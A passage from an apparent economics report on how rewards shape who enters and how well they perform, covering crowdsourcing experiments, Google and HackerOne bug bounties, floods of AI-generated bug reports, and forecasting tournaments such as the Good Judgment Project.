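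Ho and colleagues also review an experiment relevant to crowding out. Compared with no bonus, a large bonus improved students' performance on 50 questions from IQ tests, while a very small one worsened it. The 5-cent bonus for proofreading didn't worsen performance, so it isn't clear how often small rewards backfire.

On some tasks, workers also did no better with any of the bonuses tried. Ho and colleagues asked 400 workers to transcribe short recordings of speakers with heavy accents. Workers without a bonus got about 75% of the words right, and offering $1 made no significant difference. Those who spent longer on the task didn't do noticeably better, which suggests the workers had reached the limit of their ability. In proofreading, by contrast, each extra minute was associated with finding 0.42 more mistakes.

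For a task like transcription, a larger reward can only improve the results by attracting different people. Ho and colleagues recommend running a small pilot at a fixed payment and checking whether people who spend longer produce better work. If they don't, a bonus for quality is probably a waste of money. Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth had reached a similar conclusion from 74 papers on laboratory experiments, finding that payment for performance helped most on tasks where more effort improves the results.

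The effect of higher pay may also depend on how closely the client can check the work. *Pay Rates and Subject Performance in Social Science Experiments* reviews several studies in which higher pay had a positive effect on workers when clients could verify the accuracy of the workers' answers. When clients only check that a worker was paying attention, higher pay tends to bring in more work of the same quality.

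### Paying forecasters at SciCast

The organisers of SciCast, a prediction market for questions about science and technology, tried paying for activity and accuracy in turn. In their paper *SciCast*, Laskey, Hanson and colleagues acknowledge support from IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies.

In *SciCast Pays Out Big!*, the blog post that announced the first test, one of the organisers complained that many colleagues saw no point in paying forecasters because they believed that people respond better to feeling involved. For four weeks in May and June 2014, SciCast offered a badge for users' profiles on Wednesdays, a $25 Amazon gift card on Fridays and both on Tuesdays. It would pick 60 winners at random from each of those days' valid forecasts and comments. The gift cards could cost at most $12,000 over the eight days they were offered.

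Users had been making fewer than 60 forecasts and comments a day, so at first almost every valid one would win. If activity rose to 600 a day, each would earn $2.50 on average. The average reward would shrink as more people took part, much as it does in a contest.

The design had two weaknesses. The prizes always fell on the same weekdays, so a forecaster could save up Monday's forecasts for Tuesday, which would make gift cards look more effective than they were. The draw also rewarded volume regardless of quality. A comment under the announcement told one user that the day's edits were "a little too noisy to all count".

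SciCast then began to pay for accuracy. At first it measured accuracy just a few weeks after each trade. A longer contest, from 7 November to 6 March, offered $2,250 in gift cards to each of the top 15 forecasters and $225 to each of the next 135. The organisers advertised a total of $86,000, but these prizes add up to $64,125.

About half of SciCast's questions were eligible for the longer contest at any one time, and the organisers hoped to compare accuracy on these with accuracy on the rest. The comparison would have been useful, though it might have exaggerated the benefit of paying if forecasters neglected the ineligible questions. Detailed results are hard to find, so SciCast provides little evidence on whether the money improved forecasts or attracted better forecasters.

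### Wage offers and the people who apply

Recruitment experiments can measure more cleanly how pay affects who applies, because an employer can test applicants before they do any work. A salary also removes the risk of working for nothing. If a higher salary attracts abler applicants, the likely reason is that abler people have better alternatives. Models of contests and bounties differ in whether they assume this.

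In 2011, the Mexican government needed to hire 350 public employees for a development programme. EDI's slides on the project, *State of Science State Capacity* (2018), list the concern that too low a wage might attract bad candidates and encourage corruption. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi used the recruitment drive to test how pay affects who applies (*Strengthening State Capabilities*, 2012).

Dal Bó and colleagues randomly varied the salary advertised across recruitment sites and gave applicants exams that measured intellectual ability, personality and motivation. They also randomised the job offers, as they explain in the 2013 published version of their paper. J-PAL's *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees* gives the sample as 1,920 people in 106 localities.

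The higher salary attracted applicants with higher IQs and more desirable personality traits. They were no less inclined towards public service, so the extra money did not appear to attract able but selfish people. This supports the view of Gal-Or and colleagues that higher rewards attract more skilled people, at least for ordinary public-sector jobs.

People were also more likely to accept the job when it paid more. Dal Bó and colleagues estimate an elasticity of labour supply of around 2, which means that a 10% higher salary would increase the number of people willing to take the job by about 20%. Applicants were much less likely to accept posts that were far away or in worse-off municipalities, but higher pay partly offset this effect.

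In an experiment in Uganda, published in 2019, Erika Deserranno varied what potential applicants heard about the likely earnings from a new job as a village health promoter. Higher expected earnings attracted more applicants but discouraged people with strong prosocial preferences from applying. Promoters with those preferences stayed longer and performed better. Applicants seem to have taken the higher pay as a sign that the job did less for the community.

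Higher pay brought in more people in both experiments, but the results differ on whether it put off the most public-spirited ones. One possible explanation is that the Ugandan job was new, so applicants had little besides the pay from which to infer what it involved, while Mexican applicants may have had a clearer idea of what a government job was like. If so, a sponsor who raises the reward for an unfamiliar task could put off fewer public-spirited people by explaining clearly what the work is for.

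### Whose decisions the experiments could change

The rewards in the online experiments were small. The largest prize on Taskcn was worth about $44, Ho and colleagues paid bonuses of at most $1, and the best individual in a TopCoder room won $500. Apart from the NASA problem, the tasks were fairly routine, and sponsors could judge the results against a known answer or a simple scale.

An experiment that compares two rewards can detect sorting only among people who would enter for the larger reward but not the smaller. On Taskcn, these were people willing to translate a document for a chance at $44 but not $15. The money-minded expert from the earlier worked example, who needs at least $20,000 to enter, would have ignored both offers. That such people don't appear in the results doesn't mean that money can't attract them.

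The experiments also drew mainly on people who were already using a platform or looking for work. TopCoder's members most resembled the experts a security bounty is meant to attract, but they joined the NASA contest before they knew whether their room would have a prize. None of these experiments tested whether a large reward could attract busy professionals who had never considered taking part.

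An experiment that randomly varied the reward would be expensive. A sponsor might post 20 similar bounties and randomly set half at $25,000 and half at $75,000, which would cost $1 million if people claimed them all. The sponsor would also need 20 equally difficult problems and some record of the entrants' earlier work. Companies that already run bounty programmes are more likely to change the reward for everyone at once, which leaves researchers to compare entrants from before and after the change.

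## Evidence from software bug bounties

In July 2024, Google raised the top reward in its main bounty programme from $31,337 to $101,010. Rewards there had hardly changed since 2013. Wang and colleagues, who all have ties to Google Research, used the company's internal records to see which bugs came in before and after the increase and who found them.

The size of the increase depended on the target. The top reward is for remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands of their choice on Google's servers. This reward more than tripled for Google's most sensitive systems but stayed between $1,337 and $5,000 for some low-priority ones, such as those of certain companies Google had bought. Existing bug hunters therefore had a new reason to switch targets, even if they had no more hours to spare.

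### More bugs, and more serious ones

Wang and colleagues counted 957 bugs that 487 people found between January 2023 and December 2024. They counted confirmed vulnerabilities instead of reports, since most reports contain no bug and several people may report the same bug. For comparison, they used another 367 bugs from two Google programmes whose rewards stayed the same, one for abuse of Google's products and one for open-source software.

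The analysis excludes bugs that came from research grants and in-person events, which Google often aims at its best bug hunters. Google held a large event in October 2024 and offered a large grant that December, so some of the most skilled hunters may have been too busy to take part as usual. The results therefore probably understate the effect of the reward increase.

After the reward increase, the programme received 12.9 more bugs a month, a rise of 37%, but the number might have been growing anyway. To check whether the money caused the rise, Wang and colleagues fitted one straight line to the months before July 2024 and another to the months after, and measured the jump between them. They estimated a jump of about 10 bugs a month, with a 95% confidence interval of −8 to 28, so there may have been no jump at all. Bugs can take months to find, so this test could miss an effect that built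 up slowly. But the second line was no steeper than the first, so there was no sign of a gradual effect either.

Publicity is another possible cause. In October 2024, Google launched a separate bounty programme for its Cloud products, with rewards similar to the new ones. Cloud bugs had made up about 40% of the main programme's total before the split, and Wang and colleagues included them throughout. When they excluded Cloud bugs, the overall rise disappeared.

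The evidence is better for the most valuable bugs, whose number still rose when the Cloud products were excluded. Wang and colleagues looked at bugs of high or critical severity, bugs with unusually good ("high merit") reports, and bugs in Tier 0, the most sensitive systems. One bug can belong to more than one of these groups.

| Type of bug | Bugs a month before | Bugs a month after | Elasticity | 95% interval |
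|---|---|---|---|---|
| High severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.58 |
| High merit | 1.5 | 4.7 | 1.34 | 0.36 to 5.39 |
| Tier 0 | about 0.3 | about 3.3 | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |

The elasticity is the percentage rise in bugs divided by the percentage rise in the average amount Google paid for them. High-severity bugs rose by 55% while the average payment rose by 230%, from $2,292 to $7,558, which gives an elasticity of 0.24. High-merit bugs rose by 211% while their average payment rose by 157%, which gives an elasticity above 1. But the interval for high-merit bugs includes values well below 1, so their number could have responded less than proportionally to the rise in pay.

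The estimate for Tier 0 is so imprecise because Google had received very few of these bugs before the increase, an average of 0.3 a month, or about six in a year and a half. If bug hunters had found three instead of six, the same number of later bugs would have been a rise of about 1,900% instead of 900%, and the elasticity would have been around 15. If they had found twelve, it would have been a little over 3. Even the bottom of the interval is above 2, so reports of top-tier bugs probably did increase strongly in response to the higher reward, but 7.24 is too imprecise to predict what another increase would do.

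Tier 0 bugs also showed a statistically significant jump, of about 2.3 more a month from July 2024. The jump in high-merit bugs narrowly missed significance on the same test. Neither type rose significantly in the two comparison programmes. Wang and colleagues consider the Tier 0 jump the closest they come to causal evidence, though another event at the same time could explain it.

The new reward table itself might be one such event. The old table's top column covered applications that could let an attacker take over a Google account, while the new table's top column covers "Tier 0 domains" and anything with global impact. If reviewers applied the Tier 0 label more readily once the table used it, some of the rise would come from labelling. This would matter less for high-merit bugs, because the high-merit label describes the report, not the target.

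Wang and colleagues have revised their paper since first posting it in September 2025, so older summaries give different figures. Help Net Security's *How to get better results from bug bounty programs without wasting money* (2025) reports that doubling payouts raised total submissions by about 20% and that top-tier reports tripled. In the current version of the paper, top-tier reports rose about tenfold.

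The extra bugs were fairly expensive. Going by the averages, Google spent about $23,000 a month on high-severity bugs before the increase and $116,000 after, and received about five and a half more a month. Each additional bug therefore cost roughly $17,000, more than twice the new average payment, because the higher rewards also went to people who would have reported their bugs for the old rewards. The extra spending could still be worthwhile if the bugs were serious enough.

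The increase in Tier 0 and high-merit bugs may have been partly temporary. Total bugs kept growing into 2025, but these tapered off later that year. Wang and colleagues suggest that people may have found many of the easier ones in late 2024, leaving harder ones. The comparison programmes are less useful for 2025, because Google added AI products to one of them and bug hunters started finding flaws in those products.

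### Veterans and newcomers

Many of the additional serious bugs came from people who were already in the programme. Wang and colleagues call anyone who had submitted a report before the reward increase a veteran. After the increase, veterans found a larger share of Tier 0 and high-merit bugs, while their share of all bugs hardly changed. The mix of bugs also shifted away from Tier 2, which covers ordinary Google applications. The most likely explanation is that veterans moved from these applications to better-paid targets.

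This is an incentive effect, since the same people did more valuable work. It also means Google had already attracted people who could find its worst flaws when the top reward was $31,337, but they were spending their time on something else. Even if a sponsor can show that skilled people entered a bounty programme, it can't assume they searched for the most serious failures.

The evidence on newcomers is harder to interpret. The number of people submitting their first report each month was about the same before and after the increase. Most newcomers found few or no bugs in their first six months, whether they joined before or after July 2024. But a small group of the later newcomers found many more bugs than the most productive earlier ones, including more of the serious kinds. One exceptional person could not account for this difference, and none of the highly productive newcomers had moved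 from another Google programme.

Wang and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing bug hunters into two types. Professional researchers earn much of their income from bug hunting, so they compare rewards and go where the pay is best. Incidental researchers find a bug while using a product, or look for bugs as a hobby. They need enough money to make writing a report worthwhile, but beyond that a larger reward makes little difference. If most participants are incidental, a big increase in rewards would attract a few very productive newcomers but leave the total number of newcomers about the same.

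The explanation fits the results, but Wang and colleagues had no information on who was a professional and inferred the two types from those same results. They also can't tell whether the productive newcomers were more skilled than earlier ones or just worked harder. Google's newcomers had only worked for the higher rewards, unlike many of the translators on Taskcn, and the company kept no record of their hours or of the bugs they had found elsewhere. Matching their names to earlier records on other bounty platforms might settle part of the question.

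In either case, the increase brought in people who did better work, which is what Google was paying for. The reason their work was better matters more to someone who wants to know what skill a reward attracts. If the newcomers were ordinary bug hunters working long hours, a sponsor could get similar results by paying existing participants more. But if they were experts who had ignored the smaller rewards, some failures might go unfound until the pay was high enough to attract them.

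### Small bounties on HackerOne

A larger study of another bounty market found that money made much less difference. In *Hacking for good*, Sridhar and Ng (2021) analysed more than 50,000 valid reports to companies with HackerOne programmes between August 2014 and January 2020. They estimated a price elasticity between 0.1 and 0.2, so doubling a bounty would bring in only 10% to 20% more valid reports. Ng worked at HackerOne, which has a commercial interest in the conclusion that companies with little money can still benefit from bounties.

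The estimate comes from a regression that predicts how many valid reports a programme receives each month. A one-unit increase in the logarithm of the bounty is associated with 0.68 to 0.79 more reports. Dividing by the median programme's four reports a month gives an elasticity of 0.17 to 0.20. A typical programme that doubled its bounty could expect about one more valid report every two months.

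Sridhar and Ng think they probably underestimated how much higher bounties increase the number of bug reports, because they had no measure of each bug's severity. Severe bugs pay more but are harder to find, so a programme that receives a few severe ones will have a high average bounty and few reports. This would make high bounties look ineffective even if they were the reason anyone looked for severe bugs.

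Companies could also distort the estimate by raising their bounties when they are receiving fewer reports, because high bounties would then coincide with few reports. Sridhar and Ng adjusted for reverse causation in two other factors, the number of new programmes on the platform and how quickly a company fixed its bugs, but not in the bounty itself. Google's increase is easier to interpret because it happened on a known date and two other programmes left their rewards unchanged.

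The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Google's elasticity for high-severity bugs was 0.24, with an interval that contains the whole HackerOne range. The stronger responses were for Tier 0 and high-merit bugs, which can't be identified in the HackerOne data. The bounties also differed greatly in size. The median in Sridhar and Ng's data was $367, and doubling that wouldn't persuade an expert to give up a week of paid work.

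HackerOne's programme managers believed that the best bug hunters respond more to money than the rest do. They told Sridhar and Ng that beginners are eager for exposure and care little about the size of the bounty, while the best hunters have many other opportunities. In theory, we would expect this if more skilled people have better outside options. This is only the managers' impression, but they could see individual records that outsiders can't.

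If they are right, a low average elasticity could hide a strong response from the people who matter most. Sridhar and Ng cite a figure that the top 7% of bug hunters produced nearly 40% of valid reports. Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019) describes a study of 61 HackerOne programmes and one at Facebook. The study concluded that a small number of bug hunters are indispensable and that companies should design bounties to attract them. To Trail of Bits, it seemed more practical to hire security consultants on terms the company controls.

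Sridhar and Ng describe Google paying established bug hunters a retainer for regular participation, plus bonuses for results. Jack Cable, one of HackerOne's top bug hunters, found this attractive, perhaps because a retainer removes much of the risk of unpaid work. Mårten Mickos, HackerOne's chief executive at the time, played down the worry that rich companies would take all the talent. He pointed out that bug hunters need at least two or three years to build a strong reputation, so smaller companies can still draw on people who are building theirs.

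### What bug hunters say they want

Sridhar and Ng concluded that bug hunters are "largely motivated by non-monetary factors", but bug hunters disagree in surveys. For *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) asked 56 bug hunters to list everything that affected their decisions, condensed the answers to 54 factors, and had 159 bug hunters rate them for importance. They also interviewed 24 people about their reasons. Money and the chance to learn were the most important benefits, while reputation was one of the least important.

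Bug hunters can care a lot about money and still barely respond to a higher bounty, because their expected earnings also depend on their chance of finding a bug. In a survey by Akgul and colleagues, the most important difference when choosing between programmes was scope, meaning which of a company's systems bug hunters may attack. The researchers explain that bug hunters use scope to judge how likely they are to find a bug. For example, a $2,000 bounty with a 20% chance of success is worth $400 on average, while a $5,000 bounty on a small and heavily tested system, with a 2% chance, is worth $100. The company offering the $5,000 bounty might attract more people by opening up more of its systems than by doubling the bounty.

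Beginners accept low pay partly because they learn from the work. Sridhar and Ng report that most people on HackerOne worked part time and that 27% were full-time students. Experts will probably learn less from another routine search for bugs, so money would have to make up more of their reward.

The low rating for reputation casts doubt on the idea, from the model by Gal-Or and colleagues, that public credit can replace some of the cash. But people may understate how much they care about status, and Sridhar and Ng note that companies receive far more attention from bug hunters when they start publishing the bugs found in their systems.

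Bug hunters complained most about communication. Companies responded slowly or disputed how serious a bug was, which affects the payment. Such disputes make a posted reward worth less than it appears. Jukka Seppänen, who runs security at the cloud company UpCloud, told Help Net Security that the experience of bug hunters "matters more than reward tables".

Akgul and colleagues recruited most of their survey participants by messaging people who had recently made a public bug report. These people had already decided that bounties were worth their time, so their answers can't show what would persuade an expert who had never taken part. The interviews may overrepresent less successful bug hunters, because the $20 gift card offered for an interview would be little incentive to someone who earns thousands of dollars from a single bug.

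### Competing programmes and exploit brokers

Google raised its rewards when, as far as Wang and colleagues could tell, its main competitors did not, so some of the productive newcomers may have come from rival programmes. If every company tripled its rewards at once, each would probably gain less, because the same experts would have less reason to switch programmes. Companies might still gain something overall if professionals gave up other work to look for bugs.

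Evidence is mixed on how much new programmes draw people away from older ones. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow* (2016) analysed public HackerOne data and found that new programmes reduced the number of reports to older ones. Sridhar and Ng objected that companies may join a platform because its existing programmes are doing well, which would confound the comparison. They found no clear effect from new programmes in their own larger dataset, and suggested that HackerOne had recruited enough bug hunters to keep up with the added programmes. Both studies counted reports, so neither can show whether the best people moved.

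A programme also becomes less attractive as people find the easy bugs. Sridhar and Ng estimated that the oldest quarter of programmes received at least 2.5 fewer reports a month than the newest quarter, a large gap when the median is four. A company could offset this by raising its reward over time. *Given Enough Eyeballs* describes an auction in which the reward for a bug rises steadily until someone reports it. A bug hunter who waits can earn more, but gets nothing if someone else reports the bug first.

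For the most serious bugs, a company also competes with exploit brokers, which buy details of unfixed flaws and resell them, potentially to people who want to break into systems. Wang and colleagues note that brokers tend to offer orders of magnitude more than bounty programmes, but for a much narrower set of bugs. Reliable prices are scarce because the trade is secretive. *The economics of vulnerability*, a blog post by the security company Secuna, repeats a report that exploit prices rose by 1,240% over six years. That would be a much larger increase than Google's, but the post is weak evidence for it.

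Brokers give the people a top-tier bounty is meant to attract another way to make money from what they find. Someone who finds a routine flaw in a website has no use for a broker, but someone who can take control of Google's servers might give up a fortune by reporting the flaw to Google. Many would report it anyway, for ethical or legal reasons. But some of the additional Tier 0 bugs could have come from people who would otherwise have sold them, in which case the higher reward did more to redirect bugs to Google than to increase the number found.

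Sridhar and Ng found that financial companies received about 2.3 fewer valid reports a month than companies in most other industries. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, has suggested that people are less inclined to report flaws that criminals can easily turn into money, and stolen bank accounts are worth more to criminals than stolen social media passwords. Banks may also have better security, and so fewer bugs to report.

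### Reports written by AI

All this evidence predates AI tools that can easily write a bug report. Since 2025, people with no knowledge of security have been able to ask a chatbot to find a flaw in a program and submit whatever it produces. Companies and volunteers who run open-source projects have received large numbers of these reports, many describing flaws that don't exist.

The entry condition explains why. The novice in the earlier worked example, whose time is worth $15 an hour, needed a $15,000 prize to enter for the money. If a chatbot reduces the work from ten hours to ten minutes, that time costs only $2.50, and a $2,500 bounty is enough even with a 0.1% chance of success. The sponsor would then need someone who understands the code to read about a thousand such reports to find one real bug.

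The open-source project curl, whose software transfers data over the internet, started its bug bounty in April 2019. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), on the blog of the project's founder, Daniel Stenberg, announced that the bounty would end on 31 January 2026 to try to reduce what the post calls "terror reporting". According to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, Stenberg had first asked people to declare whether they had used AI. Three or four did so before people stopped admitting it. Banning people didn't work well either, because they could open a new account the next day, but public shaming helped a little.

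TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's notice, which said the bounty gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". Curl still accepts reports but no longer pays for them. The project is betting that people who find real bugs care less about the money than people who make bugs up. The HackerOne results make this plausible for ordinary bugs, but Google's experience suggests that a project could lose reports of some of the most serious ones.

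Stenberg doesn't object to AI as such. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes an account saying he knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections in curl. A rule against AI would therefore exclude some useful entrants along with the bad ones, even if a project could enforce it.

Larger companies have also restricted their programmes. GitHub, which hosts software projects, split its bounty into a public scheme and a private one after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Moving work to a private programme may reduce invalid reports but also attract fewer bug hunters. Using older figures from HackerOne, Sridhar and Ng report that public programmes attracted 3.5 times as many bug hunters as private ones but received about ten times as many invalid reports.

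On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty. It cited a large rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (quoted in Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Google promised an update in early 2027 and asked people to use its other programmes in the meantime. *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) reports similar complaints across the technology industry.

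Wang and colleagues chose this programme as one of the two comparisons in their study because its rewards had stayed about the same since 2022. Those rewards had once brought in a manageable number of reports, but the volume overwhelmed reviewers once reports became easy to write. Invalid reports were already common in 2019, when Trail of Bits noted that only 4% to 5% of the bugs submitted to public programmes at Google, Facebook and GitHub were eligible for payment.

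AI tools may also be helping people find real bugs. Wang and colleagues saw more newcomers join Google's main programme in 2025, including more who found at least one genuine bug in their first six months. They suggest that the higher rewards may have had a delayed effect, or that better AI tools may have made it easier to start. A successful report is now weaker evidence of skill, since a beginner with a good model may submit the same bug as an experienced professional.

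Companies can use these systems themselves. *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026) describes Google's AI agents finding flaws that people had missed for years, while the company was warning about invented bugs in outside reports. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* also quotes Stenberg on Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic offered open-source projects access to its latest model. A company that can run a strong model on its own code has little reason to pay outsiders for bugs the model would have found. Its bounty would need to attract people who can find what the model misses, and they may expect considerably more than $367.

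## Forecasting tournaments and the people they attract

The best-known case of a small payment attracting very skilled people is a forecasting tournament that IARPA ran from 2011 to 2015. Five research teams recruited members of the public to forecast world events and competed for the best Brier scores. Questions ranged from the price of crude oil to changes of leadership in Russia and Zimbabwe. The Good Judgment Project, led by psychologists at the University of Pennsylvania and Berkeley, won.

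The project paid a flat honorarium. In the first season, anyone who made at least 25 forecasts received a $150 gift certificate, regardless of accuracy. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) reports that the payment rose to $250 in later seasons, plus $100 for returning forecasters. After each season, the project invited the top 2% of forecasters to join teams of "superforecasters". These teams later forecast more accurately than professional intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

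*Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), by project leaders Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, attributes roughly 10% of their forecasters' advantage over those in the other teams to recruiting and keeping better people. Training forecasters to avoid common errors of judgment gave an advantage of about 10% over no training, and working in teams or prediction markets gave about 10% over working alone. Better statistical methods for combining the forecasts added 35% over a simple average.

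Each of these four figures has its own baseline, so they aren't shares of one total. Read literally, the first figure means that recruitment produced 10% of the project's lead over the other teams. The project's best method beat those teams by 40%, so recruitment would account for about four percentage points. But Tetlock and colleagues may have meant that their recruits were 10% more accurate. Under either reading, the recruitment figure is the least certain of the four, because the project randomly assigned its own forecasters to training and teams, but nobody randomly assigned people to the five research teams.

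### Why $150 was enough

The project advertised through email lists, professional societies, research institutes and alumni associations. *Get paid to train your rationality*, a 2011 post on the internet forum LessWrong, quotes the invitation, in which the project asked for people who had a bachelor's degree and were curious about their own forecasting ability, and added that "Self-knowledge is its own reward". One reader replied that they would probably want to take part even without payment. Another was already recording predictions on a website for fun.

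Recruits had to spend about two hours on tests of reasoning and political knowledge, and another hour on training, before they could forecast. This was a barrier to entry, like the deposits that some bug-bounty platforms require, but it was a low one for people who enjoy such tests. Those people may well be better at forecasting than people who don't.

A commenter on the LessWrong post estimated that the project would take six to ten hours a year, which makes $150 worth $15 to $25 an hour. That rate might persuade someone to sign up, but it can't explain how much work the best forecasters did. The average superforecaster answered more than 70% of the questions and made over five forecasts on each. In the fourth season, which had 136 questions, that comes to about 475 forecasts. At ten minutes each, they would take almost 80 hours, and a returning forecaster's $350 would be worth about $4.40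 an hour. The first 25 forecasts earned the whole payment, so the other 450 or so didn't add to it.

Most of the reward for those forecasts must have been interest and status. Leaderboards displayed the top 50 forecasters, and superforecasters received a title and free trips to university workshops. Many other people still lost interest. One participant reported in the comments on the LessWrong post that the organisers were having trouble keeping everyone active.

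The number of recruits probably mattered more than what motivated them. The project had between 1,000 and 3,000 forecasters a season, so the top 2% was 20 to 60 people. The payment only had to attract enough people that some would be very skilled, because the project could identify them afterwards from their scores.

This can be an expensive way to find experts. Paying $250 to each of 3,000 people would cost $750,000, or $12,500 for each of the 60 superforecasters identified. The actual cost was lower because not everyone made 25 forecasts, and the project also used the forecasts of the people it didn't select. This method also requires a task that many people can attempt in their spare time and that gives even the unsuccessful ones a meaningful score. A bounty that pays only for a universal jailbreak doesn't provide such a score.

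The project can't show who a larger payment would have attracted, because it raised the honorarium for everyone at once and had no records of the people who ignored the invitation. Someone who makes forecasts for an investment fund might have beaten all the superforecasters, but probably wouldn't have signed up for the money.

### Small groups of proven forecasters

Other experts gave the project's leaders conflicting advice on whether to put the top 2% in special teams. In the second season, five teams of 12 superforecasters beat the accuracy targets that IARPA had set for the fourth. Tetlock and colleagues also found no decline from one year to the next, although one sceptic had told the leaders to "Expect nothing", arguing that the supposed stars had been lucky and would soon fall back towards the average.

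In the fourth season, Atanasov and colleagues tested whether these small groups of superforecasters could beat crowds of ordinary forecasters more than three times as large. Some people gave probabilities and discussed them in teams, while others traded in a play-money prediction market. The table shows the average Brier score of each group's combined forecast, where lower is better.

| Method | Ordinary forecasters | Superforecasters |
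|---|---|---|
| Teams | 0.203 (430 people) | 0.156 (139 people) |
| Prediction market | 0.215 (404 people) | 0.173 (122 people) |

The superforecasters' scores were about 21% better overall, while the difference between teams and markets was not statistically significant. A simple average of the forecasts from just two teams of superforecasters, roughly 24 to 28 people, beat the combined forecast of all 430 ordinary team members, even when Atanasov and colleagues used their best statistical method for the larger crowd.

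Some of this advantage came from practice. Every superforecaster had qualified in an earlier season, whereas 62% of the ordinary forecasters had only just joined. Superforecasters also worked with each other, and the title may have encouraged them to try harder. Tetlock and colleagues hoped to test this by giving ordinary forecasters a flattering label too. The 21% is therefore the combined benefit of selection and these other conditions, and selection by itself probably contributed less.

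Forecasters' rankings in one season partly predicted their rankings in the next. Among ordinary forecasters who gave probabilities, the correlation between the two was 0.38, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Among market traders it was 0.20, perhaps because a single large bet can decide a trader's earnings. These figures exclude anyone who became a superforecaster, so they are probably lower than they would be for the whole field.

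### How soon skill becomes visible

Atanasov and Himmelstein's advice to ask a hundred or more questions is hard to follow if a sponsor needs good forecasters quickly. IARPA's next tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, provides some evidence on how much sooner a sponsor can find them. In 2018, one of its research groups received 1,939 unpaid volunteers who had completed a long set of tests. Only 559 of them made any forecasts, and 326 made at least five.

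Before any questions had been settled, the group had only test results and details such as age and education, which explained about 14% of the differences in accuracy between forecasters. By the time 20 questions had been settled, a volunteer's record predicted accuracy better than the tests did. At first, the most useful part of that record was the number of forecasts the person had made. Past accuracy became more useful after about 40 questions. With 80 questions, the best model explained 57% of the differences.

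In 2019, the group used paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk instead. Their records again became better predictors than the tests within 20 questions, but it took 200 questions to explain 53% of the differences. This is probably because the group asked more than twice as many questions that year, so each one had received fewer forecasts at any given point. On quizzes about world affairs, 67% of the paid workers overestimated their knowledge, compared with 39% of the volunteers. The two quizzes differed in length and the groups differed in education, so payment may not be the reason. But it would make sense if people who forecast without pay had a better idea of what they know than people who forecast because it is a paid task.

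### Why the winner may not be the best

A sponsor who selects 60 people can tolerate a few who were merely lucky. Luck matters more when the prize goes to whoever comes first.

*Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) compares an imaginary forecaster who knows the true probability of every event with one who is always ten percentage points off. When the true probability is 50%, luck typically moves the second forecaster's score on a single question ten times as much as the error worsens it on average. Over more questions, luck has a smaller effect on the average score, while the effect of the error stays the same. After 100 questions the two effects are equal in size, and the worse forecaster still has a 16% chance of finishing ahead. After 400 questions, the chance is about 2%.

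The chance of losing to at least one inferior rival grows with the number of rivals, and a tournament may have hundreds. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) simulated a tournament with 100 questions and 300 contestants, whose typical errors ranged evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. The most accurate contestants never won. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate.

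This happens because the best contestants make nearly the same forecasts and so get nearly the same scores. Less accurate contestants differ from one another more, and a few of them will happen to err in the direction of what occurs. Suppose every event has a 50% chance. A perfect forecaster says 50% each time and always gets the same total score. Someone who says 40% or 60% at random will do worse on average, but has about a 15% chance of getting a better total over 100 questions. If 100 people forecast like this, around 15 of them will beat the perfect forecaster.

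The effect is weaker when nobody is that accurate. In a version where typical errors ran from 15 to 45 points, better forecasters were more likely to win, though by less than one might expect. Aldous also assumed that contestants make their errors independently. Real contestants read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction, so fewer of them would arrive at a winning combination by luck.

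The superforecasters' continued success shows that luck didn't overwhelm skill in the Good Judgment Project. But the project picked dozens of people and then tested them on new questions. A group chosen this way can be far better than average without including the best forecaster, and a prize for first place depends on finding that one person.

Luck also affects who will bother to enter. Suppose the best of 300 contestants has a 2% chance of winning a $50,000 prize. That chance is worth $1,000 on average, which is poor pay for answering 100 questions carefully. A mediocre contestant who spends a few evenings on it may have a 1% chance, worth $500. Because the chance of winning a short forecasting tournament rises slowly with skill, an expert may need a larger prize than a novice to make entering worthwhile. Adding questions would improve the expert's chance of winning but also take more of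 the expert's time.

MacKay won such a tournament, held in the mathematics department at York for the 2010 football World Cup, by 0.002 points. By MacKay's own rule of thumb, the margin would have had to be about 0.02 to show that the winner was almost certainly the best forecaster.

### What prizes do to forecasts

A Brier score rewards people for giving their honest probabilities as long as they want the best score on average. A prize for first place changes what they want. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two people who forecast one event, and the person with the better score wins.

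Two forecasters, Anna and Ben, are competing for one prize. Anna thinks the event has an 80% chance and expects Ben to say 90%. If she says 80%, she will beat him only if the event doesn't happen, which gives her a 20% chance of the prize by her own estimate. If she says 95%, she will beat him if it does happen, which gives her an 80% chance. Exaggerating therefore makes her four times as likely to win, even though it worsens her expected Brier score from 0.32 to 0.365.

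Exaggerating a forecast helps most when there are few questions and the other contestants make similar forecasts. Sempere's *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions* gives the example of a contest that asked by how much Joe Biden would win or lose Georgia and had a prize only for first place. A close race was the most likely outcome, but most contestants would predict one, so an extreme forecast could offer a better chance of coming first.

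Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, estimated how much a forecaster could gain by distorting forecasts. They simulated a perfect forecaster competing with 30 others on five questions, with prizes for the top three. When honest, the perfect forecaster won a prize 13.5% of the time, little better than the 10% or so expected by chance. Distorting the forecast on one question raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. Distorting any one question helped much less once the tournament had about ten questions.

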